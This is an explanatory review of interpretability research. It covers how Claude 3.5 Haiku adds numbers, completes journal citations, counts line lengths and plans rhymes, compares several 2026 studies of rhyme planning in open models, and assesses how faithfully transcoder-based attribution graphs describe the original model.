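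Other researchers had already reported neurons and features that respond to one concept in several languages, so the content of these variables was expected. Less predictably, when the model is asked in English for the opposite of "small", features that recognise an English opening quotation mark promote the answer "large" mostly by suppressing other features that would have suppressed it. Lindsey and colleagues take this as one sign that English is the model's default output language, even though much of the processing in the middle layers is common to all three languages.

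### How the model adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows Claude 3.5 Haiku using two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and the other for its last digit. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add up the tens.

On the first path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to promote 95.

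The last digit is enough to correct the rough path's estimate as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer, 95, because that is the closest number ending in 5. An estimate of 88 would have led to 85 instead.

To see what each feature responds to, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes, and a feature for a particular sum produces a diagonal line. The pattern repeats every ten squares when only the last digits matter, and its lines widen into bands when only the rough size matters.

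Some features appeared as isolated points, or as points repeated every ten squares. The researchers call these lookup table features because each stores one entry of an addition table, such as the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. There is a mathematical reason for the model to need them. A feature is active when the total of its inputs is above some threshold. Suppose that a feature receives $u(a)$ from the first number and $v(b)$ from the second. Then

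$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

For the feature to detect sums of 5, both brackets on the left must be above the threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above it too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't produce a feature for all sums of 5 and no others. The model needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs, and a later feature can combine the pairs that have the right sum.

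When the researchers suppressed the features for the last digit of either number, the last-digit path shut down but the rough path stayed largely intact. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 made the model output 98 with high confidence. This looks like the result of adding 9 to itself for the last digit while keeping the sum's approximate size. By that logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model output 91. The separation into two paths is therefore well supported, but the match between 98 and this explanation may be a coincidence.

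These variables were only partly unanticipated. Studies of neurons in other models had already described addition as a combination of rough rules about size and remainders, so specialists had some idea of what they might find. Someone who expected the model to use the school method, however, would have trained a probe for the carried 1 and would not have thought of a feature for "about 36 plus about 60". The variables' position was predictable because most of the computation takes place at the equals sign. Mainly the content of the lookup features was new, and someone who had first worked through the argument about thresholds could have deduced even that.

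An auditor who relied on the model's own explanation would have looked for the wrong variable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add the numbers and then briefly say how it had done so, it described the school method, including the carried 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before and no sign of the school method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gives it no insight into its own method.

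### An addition feature in a journal citation

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active on many texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The latest observation began at minute 6, and the feature is active just before the model predicts its end time, minute 45.

It is also active on academic references, such as a citation that begins "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", where 36 is the volume number, 837 is the page, and 1 is the first digit of the year. The model correctly continues with "995". The journal *Polymer* began in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, the sum is 1995, and the last digits to add are 6 and 9.

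Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer back and found five features they had already seen in their graphs of ordinary sums. They also found two groups of features about the journal. One group represents journals founded around 1960 and supplies the rough size. The other represents journals founded in years ending in 0, from which the model can get the 9. The calculation thus has the same two paths as 36 + 59, but one of the numbers never appears in the prompt.

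The interventions make it unlikely that the model had memorised the reference. Before any intervention, "995" had a probability of 98.6%. When the researchers multiplied the lookup feature by −2, "995" dropped out of the six most likely continuations, and the top two were "997" (55%) and "993" (22%). The model still produced years in the 1990s, but with the wrong last digit. The researchers then replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, and "998" became the most likely continuation at 67%, as it should if the model is adding last digits. "995" recovered only to 18%. Most of the lookup feature's influence went through the later features for the sum, and its direct effect on the output was weak.

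These experiments changed the addition features rather than the journal features. The evidence that the model uses the founding year comes from the graph and from the fact that the arithmetic works out. A stronger test would swap in features for journals founded around a different year and check whether the predicted date moved by the right amount.

Even so, the founding year is the clearest example so far of a variable with unexpected content. Researchers could easily have got labels for it from a library catalogue, but they would have needed a reason to collect them. Most people who see a model complete a reference would assume that it had seen the reference before, and few would suspect that it is adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first issue. The variable's format was ordinary, since the features work much like those for other numbers.

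This finding came from combining tracing with a step from unsupervised search. The researchers were tracing 36 + 59 and hadn't set out to study citations. They picked one feature from the graph and read the passages on which it was most active, which is how people normally inspect features in an unsupervised search and doesn't depend on a chosen output. The passages led them to study the citation, and a second backward trace then identified the journal's founding year as another variable that went into completing it.

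The researchers could not explain how the model recognises that a reference or a table calls for addition, or how it chooses what to add. Those steps come before the part they traced, and the researchers left them for future work.

### Results that the model uses without stating them

In the citation example, the model writes the result of the addition, but many problems need a sum only as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completes with 27. A lookup feature for 4 + 5 is active, and by default it promotes the answer "9". Other features indicate the type of expression and that a multiplication remains. When these are active, the lookup feature also activates later steps that use 9 as an input, and the model doesn't output 9.

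A 9 is unsurprising in this calculation. It is more interesting that one feature has two effects with opposite consequences for the output, and the context determines which effect dominates. A researcher who looked only at the words the feature directly promotes would think it was a feature for saying "9".

An intermediate result can also affect the grammar of a sentence. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", because one dog remains, so the model has to do the subtraction before it chooses the verb. They found features that represent the remaining number and influence the verb, more often when the number was between one and three. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often compute the number but still chose the wrong verb, as in "there are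 1 dog". A probe might therefore find the right number in those models even when that number did not determine the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen built the task to make the number matter, so this also confirms an expected variable. The variable's position is a little less obvious, because the number already has an effect one word before the model writes it.

### Counting the characters in a line

Some text is broken into lines of at most a fixed width, such as 60 characters. A language model that continues such text has to predict when to start a new line. Its input is tokens, without the individual characters or the page layout, so it has to have learned how long each token is, add up the lengths since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. If the width is 60 and the current line has 52 characters, the model should start a new line before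 an eleven-letter word but not before a three-letter one.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the token lengths and represents the running count as a position on a curve in its activation space. (Manifold is the general term for such a curve or surface.) The curve bends through a few dimensions, so nearby counts have similar activations.

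Gurnee and colleagues found families of dictionary features that divide the curve into segments. One feature might be active for counts between about 30 and 40, for example, and the next for counts between about 38 and 50. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

To estimate how much room is left, attention heads "twist" the curve. A circle is enough to illustrate how this could work, although the curves in the model needn't be circles. Put a count $c$ at the point $(\cos\theta c, \sin\theta c)$ and the line width $w$ at the corresponding point for $w$. Suppose a head rotates the first point by an angle of $\theta d$, where $d$ is a fixed number of characters, and then measures how well the two points match:

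$$\text{match} = \cos\big(\theta\,(w - c - d)\big)$$

The match is best when $w - c = d$, so exactly $d$ characters remain. With a width of 60 and a count of 52, a head with $d = 8$ would match most strongly. Several heads with different rotations could together indicate how close the line is to its limit, as long as the counts don't wrap around the circle.

The last step is to decide whether to break the line. The next word fits if $r - l$ is zero or more, where $r$ is the number of characters remaining and $l$ is the length of the word (ignoring the space before it). The model arranges its estimates of $r$ and $l$ at right angles to each other, which keeps them separate and allows a straight line to divide the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If the two estimates lay along the same direction, the model could recover only a mixture of them, such as their sum. Eight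 characters remaining and a three-letter word would then look the same as three characters remaining and an eight-letter word, although only the first word fits.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions. They also found "visual illusions", their term for character sequences that hijack the counting mechanism. These illusions are useful evidence because they work through ordinary input, without anyone changing the model's activations.

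A programmer would have guessed that the variable holds the length of the line so far, because any procedure for wrapping text needs that length. Labels for a probe would also be easy to produce with a short script that counts characters. The variable's position isn't surprising either, as the model could need the count at any token where a line might end. A probe would have missed the variable's format, which is a curve, and how attention heads twist it to compare counts. Researchers who knew of earlier work on numbers arranged in circles might have suspected some sort of curve, but probably not this whole sequence of steps.

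The result also exposes a weakness in graphs that treat each feature as a separate variable. If the count is a position on a curve and each feature covers one segment, the graph for a particular line will contain only the few features for that part of the curve, which look like detectors for certain ranges of line length. A single graph doesn't show that these features belong to one continuous quantity, or that a head applies the same twist to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore argue for studying the geometry in which features lie along with the features themselves.

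## Do models choose a rhyme before writing the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to take account of a word it has not yet written when it breaks lines at the right width, and a rhyming couplet may require it to do so a whole line in advance. After the prompt "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to make sense and end in a rhyme. The model could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" beforehand and write a line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues' results suggested that the model had chosen the word in advance, although they had expected it to improvise.

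### Tracing back from "rabbit"

The researchers built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Important parts of the mechanism were on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have come together near "rabbit" instead.

Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which promote "rabbit". Other groups of features promote words containing an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

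The candidate features seem to be ordinary word features. One that the researchers found in another poem is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Someone who read the passages where it is most active would label it "green" and have no reason to connect it with planning. Its role in the poem depends on where it is active and what it affects later.

### Changing the word on the newline

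Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating the "green" feature. They made this change to one token at a time and measured the probability of different last words. Only the change at the newline had an effect. This suggests that later steps read the planned word specifically from the newline. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to write "green" soon afterwards, changing it in the middle of the second line should have worked too.

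The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for the word "like" in the second line, the "rabbit" features on the newline promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit".

They then had the model rewrite the whole second line 500 times for each intervention and found that it restructured the line to reach the new word. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, it normally follows "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". Injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

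Neither new ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word can override the rhyme. Some other successes are less graceful, such as a line about a bot "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", and one line listed as a "rabbit" success ends in "hare".

These experiments show that a word represented at the newline can shape the next line, but not how often the model plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned. We can't tell which from their graphs.

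### Forward and backward planning

Three studies released between January and May 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models. They use similar terms with different meanings, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

Hanna and Ameisen require two conditions for planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a particular word or concept causes it to write that word more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write context that prepares for that word. In the carrot poem, a "rabbit" feature on the newline meets the forward condition if it causes the model to write "rabbit" at the end, and the backward condition if it also causes the model to write "like a starving" beforehand.

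A model can plan forward without planning backward. Suppose it is completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" and already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, it was planning forward. But there is no sign of backward planning, because the next word would almost certainly be "is" whatever the capital was called.

These conditions are stricter than those in earlier work, which often counted a model as planning if a probe could predict its future words. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such experiment, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and writes another that introduces an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that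 led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The task also required little planning, since "a small, curious" could introduce a fox or many other animals.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating an early representation of some property of a later word, such as its rhyme, and backward planning as using that representation to write the words in between. Backward planning succeeds only if those words also make the later word more likely. The paper quotes a line that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with "rabbit" suppressed, "His hunger was a powerful habit", where "a powerful" leads naturally to the new ending.

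### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that didn't need a transcoder. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" or "-air", and collected 105 first lines for each group. To steer a model from group $A$ to group $B$, they averaged its activations at one token and layer over 85 lines from each group. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activation on a new line:

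$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,\left(\bar h_B - \bar h_A\right)$$

They made this change at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and chose the layer and position that worked best. The 23 models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most were pairs of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended in the correct one. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

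To test whether the earlier words in a line make its rhyme more likely, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. If the first line ended in "brick" and the second was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the model would be given only "And stood for years, enduring every". "Brick" is no longer in the prompt, so if the model still tends to choose an "-ick" word, the earlier words in the line must make that rhyme more likely. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared. Lines written under steering made the new rhyme more likely by about as much as ordinary lines did for the original one.

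Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, though it is weaker in small models. That is a broad claim to base on a comparison with chance. The test removes only one word, so a line could pass because its last few words form a familiar phrase, even if the model had not planned the rhyme before those words.

### Choosing "an" for an accountant

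Planning one word ahead is easier to test than planning a rhyme. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

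In that model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". The researchers automatically identified similar features on the other prompts by looking for ones that promoted the planned word or were often most active on texts containing it. Setting these features to zero reduced the probability of "an" where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five greatly increased it where the model had been wrong. Boosting random features didn't help. The planned-word features hardly affected cases that needed "a", probably because "a" is already the model's default.

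Most of the influence of the "accountant" features on "an" seems to pass through later features, such as those that promote "an", rather than directly raising its logit. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding the other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker.

The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models had part of the same mechanism. When they failed on a case that needed "an", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the researchers found few such features and their interventions had little effect, so the ability doesn't automatically transfer to a similar task in another language.

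Maar and colleagues also found that steering the answer to a question changed the article. For example, steering from "eye" toward "heart" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often. This happened in all 23 models, but it is weaker evidence that the noun determines the article, because the steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of questions, which could include a separate signal for the article. Holding other features fixed, as in the Qwen-3 experiment, helps to distinguish the noun's effect from that of a separate signal.

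### A rhyme retrieved near the end of the line

When Hanna and Ameisen traced couplets in the same Qwen-3 models, they found a mechanism closer to improvisation. Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began this second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These features caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy information about the "-ayed" sound, which made "laid" more likely.

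The researchers checked the timing by amplifying the features for an approaching line end fivefold near the start of the second line. In all but the smallest model, the rhyme came more than two words early. Some outputs rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The researchers had chosen couplets that the larger models normally rhymed correctly, but strongly suppressing the same features reduced those models' rate of correct rhymes to below 20%.

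The researchers then changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, suppressing the original sound and boosting one from another couplet. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a moderate success, since even the best model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention. By the researchers' definition, this result shows forward planning.

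If the model plans backward from the rhyme, steering it toward a new rhyme should also make the earlier words in the line suit the new sound. The researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then had the model finish both while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme in either case, so the words written under steering had not made it noticeably more likely.

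Those words had changed, however. In the two largest models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than an ordinary random sample did. Steering therefore affected the middle of the line without clearly preparing it for the new ending. In other studies too, a change in the intermediate words doesn't by itself establish backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, remained coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

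### Rhyme information on the newline

The original finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku concerned the newline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see which use that position.

They first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at different tokens. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the newline did clearly better than one on the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

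The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first lines ended in "fright" and "fear", and both were followed by "and hoped that". They copied the activation at one position from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" run and counted how often the line ended in a rhyme for "fear". After a successful patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear."

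These are some of the results when they replaced the activations in every layer at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, at about the depth where patching the newline started to work. Patching at the best single layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, although each percentage comes from 100 samples. A separate steering experiment with more prompts showed the same pattern.

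Ma and Rui also looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attended to the last word and used path patching on the top five together. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

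The model doesn't strictly need the newline, however. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B from attending to the newline, the last word of the first line, or both. The model still planned well by their measures when only one was blocked, though not quite as well as before, and did badly when both were. A researcher can redirect the rhyme through the newline, but the model can also get the information by another route, much as GPT-2 small could fall back on backup name movers.

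### Why the three studies disagree

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui can change the rhyme at the last word in most models, and both find that Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model uses the newline while the Qwen3 and Llama models do not. Gemma2 9B isn't a counterexample to the later study, which didn't test it. The main differences are in what each study changed and what it counted as evidence:

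| Study | Where it changed the model | Effect on the final rhyme | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or newline, using an average difference | Last word worked in all 23 models, newline mainly in two | The line favoured the new rhyme more than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Larger Qwen-3 models switched about 40% of the time | Words changed but did not clearly favour the new rhyme |
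| Ma and Rui | Last word or newline, using another prompt's activation | Last word worked in most models, newline in one | Not tested |

The disagreement about backward planning is harder to settle. Maar and colleagues included Qwen3 models and found that their lines favoured the right rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen found no clear advantage in the same family. But they ran different tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the remaining words could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, which pushed it towards the new rhyme whichever line it was finishing. This steering could have hidden a small difference between the lines.

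Both results would make sense if models usually choose a rhyme shortly before the end of the line. A phrase such as "bathed in golden" makes "light" likely even without the first line, but a model needs to plan only a few words ahead to write it. Maar and colleagues found some evidence for this timing in Gemma2 9B, where two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually contribute significantly only toward the end of the second.

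### Changing the plan or changing the sound

Suppose a model always improvises its rhymes. It writes most of the second line without taking the rhyme into account, then picks a final word that matches the end of the first line. If a researcher replaces the representation of "fright" with that of "fear", this model will use the replacement when it picks the final word, and so rhyme with "fear". The intervention works even though there was no planned rhyme for it to change.

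This is the main weakness of steering or patching the last word of the first line. Doing so is almost the same as editing the prompt. The mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3 is fairly close to this imaginary model. It still meets their condition for forward planning, because a representation of the sound causes a rhyme several words later. In couplets, forward planning as they define it can therefore include what Lindsey and colleagues would have called improvisation.

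Moving the intervention to the newline only partly solves the problem. The three heads that Ma and Rui ranked highest attend almost entirely to the last word, so they might just copy its sound to the newline for later use. Because the experiment counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, its results don't show whether Gemma-3-27B had chosen "appear" or only stored the sound that "appear" would have to match.

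A better test is to steer between two words with the same rhyme. After a first line ending in "tight", Maar and colleagues steered at the newline toward either "night" or "light". Information about the sound alone can't favour one over the other. Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. The experiment they describe used a single first line, and they regard the effect as weaker than that of steering a whole rhyme group. Still, the result is some evidence that the larger model's state at the newline can favour a specific word.

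The evidence that a model chooses a rhyming word in advance is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the newline, it has separate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which rhyme, and suppressing one leads the model to write a line that ends in the other. Injecting "green" also works when "green" doesn't rhyme with anything in the first line, which wouldn't happen if the model stored only a rhyme sound. However, Maar and colleagues point out that the original study did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line. It is therefore unclear how much Haiku also relies on attending back to that word, as the open models do.

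### What tracing contributed

The planned rhyme was unexpected mainly because of its position in the text. Researchers had already trained probes to predict future words, and labels for the planned word would have been easy to get because the model usually goes on to write it. But Lindsey and colleagues followed the graph for "rabbit" back to a line break and found candidate endings there, which they had not been looking for. The same features turned up when they traced "like".

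A search with probes could have found the rhyme at the newline, but it would have misled researchers about most models. Ma and Rui could read the rhyme there in the largest models of all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. Tracing Haiku gave researchers a hypothesis about what the rhyme information did and specific features to change.

Once that hypothesis existed, testing it in other models took much less work, because neither steering nor patching required a new dictionary. Maar and colleagues found that a vector made from a few example lines, or even one pair, could steer the most capable models. This made it practical to compare dozens of models, and the newline mechanism turned out to be uncommon among them.

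The tests that took fewer resources were less useful for finding a different mechanism. Steering showed that the last word of the first line mattered in Qwen3, but it took another set of attribution graphs to find the features that detect an approaching line end and bring the rhyme back into use. Nobody had specified those features when the search began, and a test that looked only for a planned word on the newline would have missed them.

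## How far can a traced variable be trusted?

Lindsey and colleagues explain the carrot poem by saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break, and that this representation leads it to end the next line with that word. Accepting this explanation means accepting four claims. The first is that the variable exists in the original model and not only in the transcoder's description of it. The second is that the variable contributed to this output. The third is that its label is correct, which here means that it represents a word the model will write later. The fourth, which applies if the explanation is about how the model writes couplets in general, is that the same thing happens in other poems.

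Each of the four claims can fail while the others hold. A feature's label can be right or wrong regardless of how much the feature affects the output. A mechanism well established for one prompt may be missing for another prompt or model, as the dispute over rhyme planning shows. The evidence for each claim comes from different experiments, so a strong result for one gives little support to the others.

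### How closely the copy matches the original

Attribution graphs are evidence about the original model only if the replacement model works like it. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the two models predicted the same next token about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out words that are too easy to predict.

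The completeness and replacement scores measure how heavily the local replacement model relies on its error terms. For a graph on a patent-office prompt that ends in "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Both scores describe only the replacement model, so they would be just as high if its features produced the right activations by a method the original model doesn't use.

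To compare the methods, researchers have to disturb the original model and see whether it responds as the graph implies. For each of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph from the original model in turn and compared the changes in later features with the removed feature's influence on them in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.72. A feature's influence in the graph also predicted how much removing it changed the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

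The figure of 0.72 measures how well influence ranks the effects, not how well it predicts their size. Because influence has no sign, the researchers compared it with the absolute value of each change, so a graph that showed suppression as support would score no worse. They also froze attention and held the MLP outputs fixed for a few layers, which almost guarantees that direct edges hold up and so accounts for some of the agreement.

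In a stricter test, they disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the changes in their activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. A more detailed breakdown gives 0.6 to 0.8. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. If $v$ is the change in the original model and $u$ the change in the copy, the smallest error that any rescaling of $u$ can achieve is

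$$\min_k \frac{\lVert k u - v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2} = 1 - \cos^2(u, v)$$

For a cosine of 0.8, the minimum error is 0.36. An error of 0.4 is close to that, so one layer after the disturbance, the copy gets the size of the change roughly right and is mostly wrong about its direction.

The errors compound over later layers, as the direction gets gradually worse and the size becomes badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors are the cause, because the original model keeps rescaling its residual stream after a disturbance and the copy doesn't. A link between features one or two layers apart is therefore much better supported than an effect that passes through ten layers.

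Larger dictionaries didn't help with this. The error terms had less to supply, but the larger dictionaries' responses to disturbances were slightly less accurate in direction and considerably less accurate in size. A researcher who chose a dictionary by its completeness score could pick one that matches the original model's mechanism less well.

### The same output by a different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can reproduce a layer accurately and still misdescribe it. The layer in his example computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two simple units per input:

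$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A transcoder trained on this layer normally discovers the same units. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, turn up in 5% of the training examples. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ as a whole and writes out the answer for it:

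$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original layer does not treat $p$ as special. The dedicated feature for $p$ appears because training penalises the number of active features, and handling $p$ the general way takes three features instead of one. The features for the three separate inputs also shifted so that they stayed inactive on $p$.

Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and that only the dedicated feature is active. On $p$ itself, $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature has a strength of 1 and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input drops to 0.9, the real layer's outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). But the feature's strength also drops to 0.9, so the transcoder's outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Reconstruction error on the training data would not reveal this problem, but changing one input and checking the other outputs does.

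Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input. The dedicated feature disappeared, although some other features were still slightly off. He doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition makes some of those responses meaningless, and he presents the note as preliminary. He also points out that a transcoder can stray only so far, because it has to reproduce the original activations at every layer and not just the final answer.

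The conditions for this failure are common, because training text for language models is full of licences, legal notices and famous quotations that recur word for word. Language models do memorise some of this text, and a dedicated feature is then the right description. But the feature looks the same whether or not the model has memorised the passage.

Another weakness of cross-layer transcoders is that they can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper. Suppose a network's first layer computes whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and whether exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. Its second layer computes whether both conditions hold, which they do for only four of the 16 possible inputs. A cross-layer transcoder can have a separate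 first-layer feature for each of those four inputs that writes the final answer directly to the second layer's output. It then reproduces every answer without any second-layer features.

The sparsity penalty encourages features to write to more layers, because writing to one more layer adds less to the penalty than activating one more feature. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. Two vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, if they belong to the same feature, but they count as 2 if they belong to separate features.

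Both failures matter for intermediate variables, but the second predictably removes steps from the description rather than inventing them. A cross-layer graph that shows a model going straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped Texas. This failure is less of a reason to doubt a graph that includes a Texas step.

### A trial on a mechanism that was already known

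Researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" before anyone traced the mechanism with a transcoder. Certain MLP neurons promote years after whichever starting year the sentence gives and suppress years before it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, checks whether an attribution graph leads to the same mechanism.

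The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. Its replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time, similar to Anthropic's results. They built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the strongest effects on the most likely answers, and ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years.

The features looked promising at first, but their effects on the output mostly did not depend on the starting year. The strongest input to the answer "18" was active before the later years in passages full of dates, including one year in Roman numerals. It mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature promoted every year above about 15, also with little regard to the starting year. A third did respond to the starting year, but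 only for starting years between 6 and 14, when it promoted end years from about 10 to 30.

A person who read only the passages would have called all of these "greater than" features, but two of them don't compare anything. The comparison may be spread over many narrow features like the third, each for its own range of years. The features could also differ from the known neurons because Goodfire selected features using one prompt, while the earlier study selected neurons using many. Either way, the features in the 1711 graph are relevant to the answer but are a poor guide to the rule that the known neurons follow.

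### What an intervention can establish

Changing a feature in the original model and observing the result provides evidence that no score computed inside the copy can. But the way researchers usually run this test makes it too easy to pass.

The experiments often change a whole supernode at once. In the acronym graph, the supernode that promotes a first letter D contains six features. If suppressing all six changes the answer, at least one of them matters, but the other five may have no effect. The graph implies an effect for each feature at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are too coarse to check this.

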